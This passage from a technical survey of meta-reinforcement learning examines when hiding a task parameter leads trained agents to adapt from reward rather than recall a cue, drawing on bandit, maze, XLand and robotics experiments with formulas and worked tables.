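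The usual remedy is to make the tasks mutually exclusive, so that no single rule solves all of them. In image classification, researchers randomly reassign the labels for each task, so the network has to learn from the examples which label goes with which kind of image. Wang and colleagues did the equivalent in their version of Harlow's task by picking the winning photograph at random. Yin and colleagues instead kept the labels fixed in a test with handwritten characters. Given one example of each of 20 characters, MAML labelled 7.8% of new images correctly, where guessing would give 5%. With the penalty, it reached 83.3%. They also list leaving out information about the goal as a remedy, and hidden-parameter tasks do this.

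Hiding a task's identity can be difficult. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) notes that mutually exclusive tasks take a lot of work to design and that some problems don't allow them. *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting* (2024) describes tasks whose inputs come from separate ranges of numbers, so the range alone identifies the task and one continuous function can fit them all. A designer could accidentally turn a maze into a cue task in the same way, for instance by making the walls slightly darker whenever the food is on the left.

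Yin and colleagues consider memorization a failure because they want the network to handle new tasks. Ignoring rewards is less clearly a failure in the signed maze, because the sign works as well at test as it did in training. The agent loses nothing by ignoring them unless the sign is false. Similarly, Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, do not treat insensitivity to the input as a bug, since it can be the best policy for the training tasks.

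### What training rewards and what it finds

The information argument shows which policies earn the most reward, but not which policy an agent will learn in training. This limitation matters for cue tasks as well as hidden-parameter tasks.

The argument implies that adaptation is unnecessary in the signed maze, but not that it reduces reward. At least three policies find the food on all ten visits. The agent can remember the sign throughout, follow the sign once and then repeat its last turn, or follow the sign once and then keep choosing whichever arm contained food. Only the last policy uses reward. Since all three earn the same, which one the agent learns depends on which is easiest to learn.

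Memory limits could favour the policy that uses reward. By the tenth visit, the agent saw the sign ten corridors ago but the last outcome only one corridor ago. Li and colleagues' results suggest that it is much harder to train small recurrent networks to retain a fact over a longer delay. Repeating the last turn also needs only a short memory, but agents take random actions during training, and an agent that always repeats its last turn would repeat a random wrong turn for the rest of the episode, while one that switches after finding an empty arm would recover. A network that often forgets the sign is effectively in a maze with an unreliable cue, where the gain from adapting is positive.

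So a cue task with many trials could produce agents that learn from reward to make up for poor memory, but this is not an established finding. The sine-curve experiment is evidence against it, but its cue was always in view, so the result may not apply to cues that are hard to remember. The claim that cue tasks don't produce adaptation is safest when the cue is reliable, easy to remember and sufficient for the whole episode.

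Hidden-parameter tasks reward learning from reward, but training may not produce an agent that does it. Ortega and colleagues assume that training finds the best possible solution, which they call "a very strong assumption". Whether it holds depends on the network, its memory capacity, the optimiser and the tasks. Tasks with simple sufficient statistics should be easier to learn, as in the bandit where 1,024 sequences reduce to 11 balances. If every history needed a different response, the number of responses to learn would grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

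The object-choice results fit this caution. Learning from the first outcome could add up to nine points per episode, but fewer than half of the seeds reached the maximum even with the best settings. Lange and Sprekeler add that the best policy in a hidden-parameter task is sometimes not to learn, and that some trained networks never explore when learning increases reward only slightly.

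## Is hiding the task parameter enough to produce adaptation?

Hiding the task parameter is not enough to produce adaptation. Some hidden-parameter tasks produce agents that make the same choice in every episode, whatever reward it brings. In some of these tasks that is the best policy, because an agent would lose more reward finding out the parameter than it would gain from knowing it. The simplest example is a task with one trial per episode. In others, an agent that adapted would earn much more, but training fails to produce one. Both kinds of agent ignore the rewards they receive, so to tell them apart we need to know how much the best policy for the task would earn.

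### When learning costs more than it earns

Lange and Sprekeler designed a two-armed bandit for which they could calculate when learning is worthwhile. The first arm always gives a reward of 0. The second has a mean reward μ, which is the task parameter. At the start of each episode, they draw μ from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σp. Each pull of the second arm gives μ plus random noise with standard deviation σl. The second arm is worse on average, but it is better in some episodes.

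Suppose an agent has T pulls. It spends the first n on the uncertain arm and then stays with whichever arm looks better. If the n payouts average r̄, its estimate of μ is

μ̂ = (−1/σp² + n·r̄/σl²) / (1/σp² + n/σl²).

This is a weighted average of −1, the agent's expectation before it has tried the arm, and r̄, what it has observed. The observations count for more when there are many of them and the noise is low. The best number of exploratory pulls is

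n* = argmax_n { −n + E[(T − n) · μ · P(μ̂ > 0)] }.

The first term is the reward the agent loses by exploring, which averages 1 per pull. The second is the reward from the remaining T − n pulls, each of which gives μ if the agent has settled on the uncertain arm and 0 otherwise.

The table applies the formula to a few cases. Its last column gives the expected gain over an agent that always takes the safe arm.

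| Pulls (T) | Spread of tasks (σp) | Noise (σl) | Best n | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | almost 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 17 | 42 |

With a spread of 0.5, the uncertain arm is better in only 2.3% of episodes. A single pull would reveal μ almost exactly, but an agent that made that pull would lose 0.58 per episode on average. With a spread of 1, the uncertain arm is better in about 16% of episodes, and learning is worthwhile if the noise is low. If the noise doubles, recognising a good arm takes so many pulls that learning is no longer worthwhile in an episode of 100 pulls, though it is in an episode of 1,000.

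Lange and Sprekeler therefore distinguish a learning regime, where the best policy is to explore and then use what the agent has found, from a regime where the best policy is always to choose the safe arm. The boundary between them is sharp, and the learning regime grows as episodes get longer.

However, the formula underestimates the value of exploring because it assumes that the agent decides on n in advance. A more flexible agent can stop after a bad start. With 100 pulls, a spread of 1 and noise of 2, exploring isn't worthwhile according to the formula. But an agent could gain about 0.9 per episode by pulling the uncertain arm once, and then five more times only if its estimate had risen from −1 to at least −0.7. The true learning regime is therefore somewhat larger than the formula implies, but the fixed-choice regime doesn't disappear. In the first row of the table, one pull reveals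 nearly everything, so stopping early doesn't help.

Trained networks showed the same two regimes. Lange and Sprekeler trained LSTMs with RL² on a grid of values for σp and σl. They then froze the weights and counted how often each network pulled the uncertain arm in test episodes where that arm was worse. Networks explored if they were trained where learning is worthwhile, but not if they were trained well outside that regime. The boundary moved with the length of the episode, as the theory predicts.

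They also examined the internal states of one network from each regime. In the network that learned, the state settled in one of two places, depending on which arm was better. In the other network, the state went to the same place every time, and the network chose the safe arm even in episodes where the uncertain arm was better. Both networks received the reward as an input, so an agent can have everything it needs to learn from reward and still not do so.

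Wang and colleagues' two-armed bandits don't have this problem because neither arm is better on average, so an agent loses no expected reward by trying either one first. Hiding the task parameter is less effective at producing adaptation when one fixed choice is good in most episodes.

### Longer episodes and harder goals

The length of the episode also determines how much an agent learns. Lange and Sprekeler tested this in a six-by-six grid with three invisible goals. The goal with a small reward was in the same place in every episode. The one with a medium reward could be in any of five places, and the one with a large reward in any of 11. The goals stayed in place throughout each episode, and after reaching one, the agent returned to its starting corner and could set out again.

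Agents trained on short episodes always walked straight to the small reward. Those trained on longer episodes searched for the medium reward, and those trained on still longer episodes searched for the large one. When too few steps remained to return to a distant goal, the agents that adapted went to the small reward instead.

These policies transferred badly to episodes of other lengths. An agent trained on short episodes didn't explore when it had 100 steps at test, because the fixed route had been the best policy in training. A test with frozen weights can therefore miss a benefit of adaptation that exists only in longer episodes, and an agent that fails to adapt in those episodes may still have been trained correctly.

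### Networks that miss the better policy

Near the boundary between the two regimes, the outcome of training depends on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks on a single setting of their bandit, just inside the regime where learning is optimal. Only the initial conditions differed. Some never pulled the uncertain arm, while the others explored it by widely varying amounts. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks behaved similarly.

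This happens because expected reward has two peaks, one at no exploration and another at a moderate amount. A little exploration can be worse than either, because the agent gives up reward for information that isn't good enough to act on. In the low-noise case in the table, two exploratory pulls are best, but with more noise and longer episodes the best number is 17. Training changes a policy in small steps, so a network near the first peak may never reach the second.

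These non-exploring networks lost little reward, because the two policies earn the same at the boundary and the better one is only slightly better just inside it. They still lost some, since flexible stopping makes exploration more valuable. The experiment is good evidence that training can settle on the wrong policy when the difference is small, but it doesn't show that large losses are common.

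### Exploration that pays only when the agent can use it

Larger losses occur when exploration lowers an agent's reward until it has learned to use what it finds. A small example, invented here for illustration, shows the problem. One arm always pays 0.5. The other pays 2 on every pull in half of the episodes, and −2 on every pull in the rest. An episode has ten pulls. An agent that explores tries the uncertain arm first, which pays 0 on average. On each later pull it makes the right choice with probability p, so its expected total is

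9(2p − 0.75).

An agent that always takes the safe arm gets a total reward of 5. If the safe arm gives 0 per pull instead of 0.5, that agent gets 0, and the explorer's expected total reward is 9(2p − 1).

| Chance of using the result correctly (p) | Explore, safe arm pays 0.5 | Never explore | Explore, safe arm pays 0 | Never explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 4.05 | 5 | 1.8 | 0 |
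| 0.7 | 5.85 | 5 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 11.25 | 5 | 9 | 0 |

An untrained network ignores the result, so its p is 0.5. When the safe arm gives a reward of 0.5, exploring reduces the agent's total reward until p reaches about 0.65. Below that, training makes the agent explore less, which gives it fewer chances to learn how to use the result. When the safe arm gives 0, any improvement in p increases reward immediately. Both versions hide the same task parameter, but only the second rewards an agent for learning to adapt a little, even though adapting well more than doubles the reward in the first.

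*First-Explore, then Exploit* reports this failure in a larger bandit. The first arm always gave a reward of 0.5, while the others gave 0 on average, and the agent could only learn about them by pulling them. Four of five networks trained with RL² only pulled the first arm, scoring 50 in 100 pulls. The average over all five was 56.1, so the remaining network must have scored about 80. Thompson sampling scored 123.3 on the same bandits. When the first arm gave 0, the RL² networks explored and scored well. This is strong evidence that the reward lost by exploring caused the failure, since little else changed between the two versions.

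The same happened in two kinds of maze. In Dark Treasure Rooms, the agent sees only its own coordinates and collects rewards by walking onto hidden squares. The rewards ranged from −4 to 2 and averaged −1, and only a third were positive. A positive square gave 1 on average each time the agent returned to it. The agent lost 3 on average while finding one, so exploring increased its total reward only if it then returned to the good squares more than three times. Agents trained with RL² or VariBAD, Zintgraf and colleagues' belief-based method, hardly moved. When the rewards lay between 0 and 2, both kinds of agent moved around and earned reasonable scores.

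In the Ray Maze, the agent can see three possible reward locations but can't tell which are good. Each has a 30% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth −1. Every RL² and VariBAD agent learned to spin on the spot, which earned a total reward of 0. An agent that explored and then used its results perfectly would earn at most 0.64.

First-Explore, the method proposed in the paper, earned 0.47 in the Ray Maze and 127.7 in the bandit. It trains one policy to explore and another to exploit, and credits the exploring policy with the reward that the exploiting policy earns afterwards, so poor rewards during exploration don't discourage exploring. Its success shows that networks can learn to adapt in these tasks, but is weaker evidence about why RL² failed, because First-Explore also did better on the versions where exploring didn't mean giving up reward.

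Wang and colleagues' agents avoided this problem in the 11-armed bandit, possibly because they could easily work out the right arm from the informative arm's payout.

### When exploring is free

Letting agents explore without losing reward doesn't always solve the problem. In *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) gave agents a first round just for exploring and counted only the reward from later rounds. They describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which an agent has no reason to gather information until it can use it, but can't learn to use the information until it has gathered it.

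In one of their tasks, four coloured buses each take the agent close to a different possible goal, and the destinations change from task to task. In the exploration round, the agent can ride the buses to find out where they go. When it later has to reach a goal, it should take the right bus immediately. Another version includes a map that shows all the destinations when the agent touches it.

One of the tested methods was E-RL², from *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018). It works like RL², except that training treats all reward from the exploration round as zero. After a million steps of training, its agents earned no more than the best agent that didn't explore. They ignored the buses and the map and walked to the goal. VariBAD took about three million steps to reach the same poor result.

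Liu and colleagues' own method, DREAM, learned to explore in both versions. During training, it gives the exploiting policy an identity number for each task, so it can learn to use the buses before the agent has learned to explore. DREAM then rewards the exploring policy for finding the information that the exploiting policy uses. At test, the agent receives no useful identity number and has to find that information itself. DREAM thus turns part of training into a cue task, which teaches the agent to act on a known task parameter.

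The bus experiments are limited evidence here, partly because each result averages only three training runs. The agent also learns a bus's destination by seeing where it arrives, so it could explore perfectly without learning anything from reward. In the version with a map, an observation reveals the task parameter outright, so this version resembles Ni and colleagues' active T-maze, where agents failed to make the detour to the sign. Agents can therefore also fail to explore when a task reveals its parameter, but this happens more often in hidden-parameter tasks, because there the agent usually has to act to get its evidence.

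Liu and colleagues also analyse a case simple enough to follow by hand. Only one action in the exploration round reveals which action will earn a reward afterwards. At first the agent can't interpret what that action reveals, so it gives the action a low value and mostly tries it by accident. With eight actions and a 10% rate of random choices, that happens about once in 80 episodes. RL² does eventually learn the right policy, but it needs far more episodes than DREAM, and the gap grows exponentially with the length of the exploration round. In practice, an agent that learns this slowly may look the same as one that will never learn.

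### Evolved agents in mazes without a sign

Researchers who evolve networks had met this problem earlier. Risi, Stanley and colleagues (2009) explain in *How novelty search escapes the deceptive trap of learning to learn* that evolution can at first improve a network's score more easily without giving it the ability to learn. If learning adds only a little to the score, evolution is likely to settle on fixed behaviour that suits the task reasonably well.

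In the ten-visit maze without a sign, a robot that always turns left finds food on five visits on average. Another robot leaves an arm after finding food there and stays after finding nothing, so it finds food at most once. Selection for reward would discard the second robot, even though its behaviour already depends on outcomes and reversing its response would make it nearly perfect.

Novelty search selects networks for behaving differently from earlier ones rather than for scoring well, so it might keep the second robot. In a T-maze where the experimenters could adjust how misleading the score was, Risi and colleagues found that novelty search did significantly better than selection for reward. In *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks With Novelty Search*, Risi, Hughes and Stanley (2010) later found that novelty search discovered intermediate behaviours that could lead to adaptation, which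 selection for reward missed. These networks could change their own connections, so the results concern how hard it is to find adaptive behaviour more than how networks with frozen weights use a memory state.

In *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios* (2008), Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues tested networks with fixed weights. Each agent visited a T-maze 100 times, collecting a reward of 1.0 in one arm or 0.2 in the other and then returning to the start. The larger reward switched arms after about 50 visits. An agent that always turned the same way would earn about 60 if it never crashed or got lost, and the best possible average was 98.8. In a harder version, agents made 200 visits to a maze with two junctions in a row and four ends.

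The experiment had three conditions, with 50 evolutionary runs in each. Fixed-weight networks could remember an outcome only in their activations. Plastic networks changed their connections continuously by an evolved rule, and modulated networks also had neurons that controlled when those changes happened. The fixed-weight networks scored far lower than the plastic ones. In the harder maze, modulated networks came close to the maximum and clearly beat the other plastic networks.

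All three kinds of network faced the same hidden parameter and the same rewards, so their results differed because of the kind of memory they had. Soltoggio and colleagues note that fixed-weight networks can in principle show learning-like behaviour, as Blynel's robots did, and conclude only that such solutions are harder to evolve. Miconi's small networks failed once their connections could no longer change, which supports the same conclusion. Neither result shows that a large LSTM trained by reinforcement learning would have the same difficulty.

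### How many training tasks?

An agent can also learn something that works only on the tasks it has practised. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, studied how this depends on the number of tasks. For each task, they took pictures of handwritten digits, multiplied the pixels by a random matrix to scramble them, and shuffled the labels, so that "3" might mean a picture of a seven. A transformer saw a series of scrambled pictures with their labels and had to label the next one.

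They found three phases as the number of training tasks grew:

- With few tasks, the network memorised them. It labelled pictures from those tasks correctly from the start and failed on new ones.
- With more tasks, it learned to identify the task. Its answers improved as it saw more examples, but only on tasks from training or very similar ones.
- With many tasks, it learned a general method that improved with more examples on new tasks too, and even on other kinds of picture. A network trained only on digits learned to classify clothing as well as one trained on clothing.

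The last phase required at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network. For comparison, Kirsch and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier that saw one picture at a time, and the number of tasks it could fit grew only in proportion to its size. The large transformer could handle a seemingly unlimited number, probably because it had switched from memorising answers to learning them from the examples.

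Memorization was possible because each task scrambled pictures in its own way, so a picture could reveal which task it came from, as in Yin and colleagues' experiments. The labels were shuffled differently in every task, but with few tasks the shuffling was effectively no longer hidden. Hiding the task parameter is therefore not enough if the agent trains on so few tasks that it recognises them all.

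Bandits prevent this kind of memorization because their observations are empty, but they still allow task identification. Suppose an agent is trained on only two bandits, whose arms give a reward 90% and 10% of the time, in either order. It needs to learn only which of the two it faces. The agent adapts, since its choices improve with its rewards, but it may do worse on other bandits. Wang and colleagues' agents, trained on bandits with correlated arms, did worse when the arms were independent.

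The experiment by Kirsch and colleagues used supervised learning, so its threshold of 8,192 is a poor guide for agents that act. The transformer received the correct label after every picture, whatever it had predicted, so it never had to explore. An agent that learns from reward sees only the outcome of the action it took. More tasks could stop such an agent from memorising, but would not by themselves make it give up reward for information. *First-Explore, then Exploit* makes a similar point about AdA, a 2023 agent trained with meta-RL on a large curriculum of complex tasks. AdA adapts to new tasks about as quickly as people do, but its developers noted that it always maximised its reward in the current round, not over the whole series. AdA may therefore depend on tasks where exploring sacrifices little reward.

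### What has to hold besides hiding

For training to produce an agent that learns from reward, a hidden-parameter task should also meet these conditions:

- The agent has enough trials left to repay the cost of learning. This depends on how widely the tasks vary and how noisy the rewards are, and a designer can sometimes calculate it in advance.
- No fixed choice earns almost as much as adapting. Otherwise some training runs may settle on the fixed choice.
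- Using rewards imperfectly already earns more than ignoring them. If it doesn't, training needs another way to reward exploration, as in First-Explore and DREAM.
- The network has a memory that training can learn to use for outcomes. A memory that could hold them in principle may not be enough.
- The training tasks are numerous and varied, and nothing in the observations identifies them.

Wang and colleagues' two-armed bandits meet all of these conditions well, and their object-choice task appears to as well, but fewer than half of the training runs on the object-choice task reached the maximum score. The conditions make adaptation more likely but don't guarantee it, and we can't predict from the task alone how often training will succeed.

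## What happens in tasks that mix the two designs?

Many tasks show the agent part of what it needs to know and hide the rest, so cue tasks and hidden-parameter tasks are two ends of a range. If the agent has nothing left to find out after using everything it can see, a good memory is enough. Otherwise it has to act and learn from what happens, which need not include a reward.

### Cues whose meaning changes

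The word "left" on the T-maze's sign means the same thing in every episode, so the weights can store its meaning. In Miconi's T-maze, the signs look different in every episode, so the agent has to learn from reward which way a sign points, even though it can see the sign.

Two tasks from 2018 have cues like this, but both also show the agent what the cues mean. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) tests an agent called MERLIN on arbitrary visuomotor mapping, a task from research on monkeys. The agent sees a picture on a screen and has to turn its view toward a target in one of four directions, depending on the picture. A correct turn earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 1. The first time a picture appears, the correct target lights up green. On later showings, the targets stay black until the agent has answered. The agent starts with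 one picture and gets another each time its number of correct answers in a row matches the number of pictures.

MERLIN made almost no errors, and it remained more accurate than a human tester as the number of pictures grew. It also did well immediately on artificial pictures made of coloured shapes and letters. This is strong evidence of recall, but the agent never had to infer a picture's meaning from its rewards, because the targets briefly flashed green and red to show the right answer even after a mistake.

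Without the green light and the flashes, this would be a hidden-parameter task. An agent that remembered which directions had failed would average 1.5 mistakes per picture before finding the right direction, while an agent that kept guessing at random would average 3.

The other task, Cued Catch, comes from *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (Stepleton, Pascanu and colleagues, 2018). Two coloured blocks approach the player, and a symbol at the bottom of the screen indicates which one to catch. There are four symbols, two for each block, and the pairing changes in every episode. Each episode starts with a teaching phase that shows which symbol goes with which block, followed by 100 trials of seven steps each. Stepleton and colleagues gave no reward on the first 40 trials, so the agent had to remember the pairing for at least 280 steps before it could receive any reward for doing so.

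An LSTM failed to learn this version. It did well when only the first five trials were unrewarded, and somewhat better than chance when the first ten were. Stepleton and colleagues' network learned the 40-trial version. It keeps a chain of running averages of its past inputs, each slower to change than the one before. Their result is about recall, because the network input they describe is an image of the grid and doesn't include the reward. A trained network that misremembered a symbol could not have learned of the mistake from its score.

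If the network did receive its rewards, it would hardly need the teaching phase. Suppose it has already learned that each block has two symbols, and it learns which block each symbol belongs to by trial and error. Its first guess is wrong half the time. The second new symbol is more likely to belong to the other block, so the network's best guess is wrong one time in three. If the first two symbols belong to the same block, the third must belong to the other. Otherwise the network has to guess, so the third symbol also adds a third of a mistake on average. The fourth follows from the other three. The total is 7/6, or about 1.2 mistakes per episode.

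An agent that started learning when the rewards began would catch the right block in about 58.8 of the 60 rewarded trials. Perfect recall of the teaching phase would score 60, and guessing would score 30. An agent that adapts or recalls perfectly would therefore gain little or nothing from the other skill, so training would probably produce whichever was easier to learn. For an LSTM that has trouble remembering across 280 steps, this could well be learning from reward, but only an experiment could settle it.

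### Visible objects with hidden values

In rapid reward valuation, another of Wayne and colleagues' tasks, the agent enters a room with eight different objects. Each object is worth either 2 points or −1, with at least two of each, and the agent can find out an object's value only by consuming it. When the agent has consumed all the 2-point objects, the same eight objects return in new positions with the same values. This continues for 90 seconds.

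The next table shows how much an agent can gain from remembering the values. In the first round, it consumes objects in random order until it has found all the good ones. In later rounds, it consumes only the good ones.

| Good objects out of eight | Expected score, first round | Score, later rounds | Gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 12 | 1.7 |

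Trying unknown objects doesn't lower the expected score, even in the least favourable case. This avoids the problem found in Dark Treasure Rooms, where an agent that explored lost reward until it could use what it had found.

MERLIN learned to try the objects quickly and remember their values. Its predictions of future reward became more accurate once it had consumed an object of a given type. MERLIN stores each memory together with a summary of what happened next. Wayne and colleagues could tell with 93% accuracy whether an object had turned out to be good from the summary stored with MERLIN's first approach to it.

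MERLIN's success depended on learning what to store by predicting its observations and future rewards. The comparison agents learned this only by trial and error. Across Wayne and colleagues' whole set of tasks, they did much worse and often failed to store or recall anything useful. During training, they could directly connect a memory with a later reward only within a window of 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds. A window ten times longer helped one of them on a few tasks, but that agent still scored lower than MERLIN. Hiding the values gave all of these agents a reason to learn from reward, but they didn't all manage to do so.

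### Tasks that come back with a label

A task can also hide its parameter the first time the agent meets it, then return with a label the agent can recognise. *Been There, Done That* (Ritter, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tests this with ten-armed bandits. In each bandit, one arm gives a reward 90% of the time and the other nine each give one 10% of the time. Each episode consists of ten pulls, and a ten-digit binary "barcode" identifies the bandit. Ten bandits each appear ten times, in random order. The experimenters then reassign the barcodes, so the network's weights can't store which arm goes with which barcode.

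Their agent combines the LSTM from Wang and colleagues' 2016 experiments with a long-term memory. At the end of an episode, it stores the LSTM's state under the bandit's label. When it sees a similar label again, it retrieves that state and adds it to the current one, through a gate that controls how much gets in. The LSTM starts fresh in every episode, but the long-term memory lasts for all 100. (The agent's memory therefore outlasts the episode, unlike in most of the earlier experiments.)

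Ritter and colleagues froze the agent's weights and analysed its behaviour in a version where the labels were handwritten characters, drawn differently each time. When a label was new, the agent explored, and its regret was similar to that of the Gittins index, UCB and Thompson sampling. Its regret was much lower the second time it encountered the label, and kept falling on later encounters. The same LSTM without the long-term memory didn't improve from one encounter to the next.

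An agent that recognises a label and so already knows the best arm can expect 9 payouts from ten pulls, while one that guesses every time can expect 1.8. But the label is useful only if the agent remembers what happened the last time it saw it. An agent that received the label as an ordinary input but had no long-term memory scored well below the full agent.

Within a later episode, the full agent relies on recall, because it can choose a good arm before it has received any reward in that episode. But what it recalls came from the rewards of its own earlier choices, so it does adapt over the 100 episodes.

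The symbolic version of Harlow's task gave similar results. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that when a labelled pair of objects returned, the agent chose correctly from the first trial. The gate let about a quarter of the stored neuron values back in almost fully and kept about 30% out almost entirely. The values it let back in came from the neurons, described earlier, that seem to store which object was rewarded.

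### When the agent can't fully trust what it remembers

The teaching phase in Cued Catch and the green light in the visuomotor task are always correct. A memory of a previous bandit is less reliable, because ten pulls may not be enough to identify the best arm. If an agent tries each arm once and remembers one that gave a reward, that arm is the best one only about 61% of the time. The best arm probably gave a reward, but each of the others had a 10% chance of giving one too. A trained agent can do better by pulling a rewarded arm again to check it, but its memory could still be wrong.

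The agent should therefore keep learning from reward when the bandit returns, even though the label is familiar. Ritter and colleagues' agent seems to have done this, since its regret kept falling after the second encounter. This is indirect evidence about unreliable cues, because they didn't vary the reliability of the memories separately from the number of encounters. In the earlier formula for a maze with an imperfect sign, the probability that the sign is right can be changed on its own.

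Ritter and colleagues also tested an agent on two-armed bandits in which each arm had its own label, rather than one label identifying the whole problem. Each bandit paired a good arm with a bad one, and both had usually appeared with different arms before. The agent retrieved a memory for only one of the two labels. That memory could include information about an arm that was no longer present, and the arm with the matching label could have moved to the other side. Regret still fell as the agent encountered the labels more often, so it could use memories that only partly matched the current bandit.

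The two-step task tests how an agent behaves when it can use both a remembered reward and recent rewards. The agent chooses between two actions, each of which usually leads to one of two end states and sometimes to the other. One end state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these probabilities have a 10% chance of swapping in each episode. For the first 50 episodes, the agent can only follow recent rewards. In the next 50, it also sees a cue from an earlier episode. If it reaches the same end state as in that episode, it receives the same reward.

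In the cued episodes, an agent with a perfect memory could ignore its recent rewards. If the remembered reward was 1, the agent should try to return to the same state, where it is certain to be rewarded again. If the remembered reward was 0, it should try the other state, which gives a reward at least 10% of the time. Ritter and colleagues fitted models of several strategies to their agent's choices and found that in these episodes it used the remembered rewards but also continued to follow recent ones.

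This is a useful but weak counterexample to the idea that a sufficient cue always stops an agent from learning from reward. The agent needed to follow recent rewards in the first 50 episodes, so it had a reason to learn to do so, and it might have continued because its memory was imperfect. The experiment doesn't show that training on the cued episodes alone would have produced an agent that learns from reward.

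### Rules that are sometimes hidden

A designer can also vary how much of the task parameter the agent sees. Bauer, Baumli, Behbahani and colleagues (2023) did this in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* when they trained AdA, the adaptive agent mentioned earlier. Its tasks take place in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, if a yellow sphere comes close to a black cube, other objects may replace them both.

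For each task, the designers choose at random which parts of the rules AdA can read. They can hide an entire rule, so that AdA is told only that the rule exists, or hide just one of its objects or the relation that triggers it, such as being near or touching. In some tasks AdA can read all the rules, while in others it has to discover them. Some rules are dead ends that use up objects needed for the goal, so AdA can't safely try every combination.

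During training, each episode had between one and six trials of 10 to 40 seconds. After each trial, the world returned to its starting state but AdA kept its memory. Bauer and colleagues tested it with frozen weights on 1,000 new tasks and compared its last-trial scores in episodes with fewer and more trials. AdA scored higher with more trials on over 80% of the tasks. A version trained partly on tasks for two cooperating players improved on almost 90% of its test tasks.

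In one test task, the goal is to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, while another destroys the objects needed to make it. In episodes of one or two trials, AdA tried different combinations and found either the solution or a dead end. With more trials, it collected the right objects more efficiently, and after eight trials it scored close to a version of AdA trained further on the test tasks.

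The 80% figure includes tasks in which AdA could read some or all of the rules, so it doesn't measure how often AdA learned a hidden rule. Even in those tasks, AdA had to find and reach the objects, as in Memory Maze, so it could improve by remembering where things were. Comparing its performance on the same tasks with the rules visible and hidden would give a better estimate of how much it learned about the rules.

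How much AdA learned from reward is also unclear. It received its last reward as an input, but it was also given its goal and could observe what happened to the objects, so the reward may have added little. For example, if two objects disappear and a black cube takes their place, AdA has evidence about the rule before it picks up the cube and earns any reward.

Hidden rules were again not enough to ensure adaptation. Bauer and colleagues compared AdA's transformer with a GRU of similar total size and concluded that the GRU couldn't adapt in these tasks. Giving the GRU attention over its stored activations recovered most of the transformer's performance. AdA also did much better when trained mainly on tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard than when trained on randomly drawn tasks. These comparisons used a single seed per condition, although Bauer and colleagues report that results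 varied little between seeds. They also mention Alchemy, an earlier benchmark that inspired XLand's rules, where a small transformer did only slightly better than a random strategy.

As in Lange and Sprekeler's gridworld, the length of the training episodes limited how long agents kept learning. Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after 13 trials. Those trained on up to 24 trials with a longer memory could adapt over episodes lasting more than 30 minutes. A longer memory without longer training episodes didn't help, probably because the agents had never needed to use it.

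When AdA had only one trial, it scored as well as an agent trained only on single-trial episodes, so training on many trials hadn't made it worse. AdA could also use information that another agent had gathered. Bauer and colleagues let a better-trained agent control AdA's character during the first trial, while AdA received the observations. AdA had trained mainly to discover solutions and never with demonstrations, but it scored higher on its later trials than it did without a demonstration. It didn't copy the demonstration perfectly, since its score on the median task was lower on the second trial than the demonstrator's had been on the first.

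### Learning from how things move

Some agents have to infer physical properties, such as friction or weight, that differ between episodes. Engineers often train robot controllers in simulations with randomly varied physics so that the controllers also work on real robots, which the simulations don't match exactly. OpenAI's robot hand for manipulating a Rubik's cube (2019) is the best-known example. Bauer and colleagues describe its training as meta-learning with an adaptive curriculum.

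A robot of this kind can often learn what it needs by watching how things move. Suppose that it has to slide a puck onto a target and doesn't know how slippery the table is. A puck that starts at speed v stops after a distance

d = v² / (2μg),

where μ measures the friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the robot releases the puck at 2 metres per second and it stops after 1 metre, the robot has seen enough to work out the friction. The distance grows with the square of the speed, so the puck will reach a target 2.25 metres away if the robot releases it at 3 metres per second.

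The robot does better on its second attempt than on its first with frozen weights, and the improvement depends on the outcome of its own action. It is adapting, but not learning from reward. If the reward is 1 for hitting the target and 0 for missing, a zero shows only that the robot missed, while the puck's final position also shows by how much and in which direction. Removing the reward from the robot's inputs would therefore not worsen its performance. In Wang and colleagues' bandits, removing the reward reduced performance to chance, because the networks had no other evidence.

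The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between two ways a robot can adapt with fixed weights. It can use the results of its own interactions, or it can use instructions, demonstrations and corrections. In one of the survey's examples, a robot assembling parts finds out from contact that a part fits more tightly than expected, which resembles a hidden parameter. A demonstration shows it the order in which to put the parts together, which resembles a cue. The robot may need both kinds of information for the same job.

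The same is true of some navigation tasks. The water maze, which psychologists use to test rats, is a tank with a hidden platform. In Ritter and colleagues' version, the agent searches a four-by-four grid for an invisible goal, and a barcode identifies the maze. After finding the goal, the agent restarts from a random square. It explored when the barcode was new and took a shortest path to the goal when the barcode returned. Wayne and colleagues' version has three mazes with walls of different colours, and their agent, MERLIN, also learned to return directly to each platform. Both agents receive a reward for reaching the goal, but Ritter and colleagues' agent also sees its position suddenly change, and the platform rises under MERLIN. Either agent could have learned where the goal was from these events alone.

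Hiding a parameter therefore gives an agent a reason to learn from whatever reveals it, which may or may not be the reward. In the puck example, the robot would need its rewards if the target were also invisible. The puck's motion would still reveal the friction, but only a reward would show that the puck had stopped in the right place.

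## How can an experimenter tell recall from adaptation?

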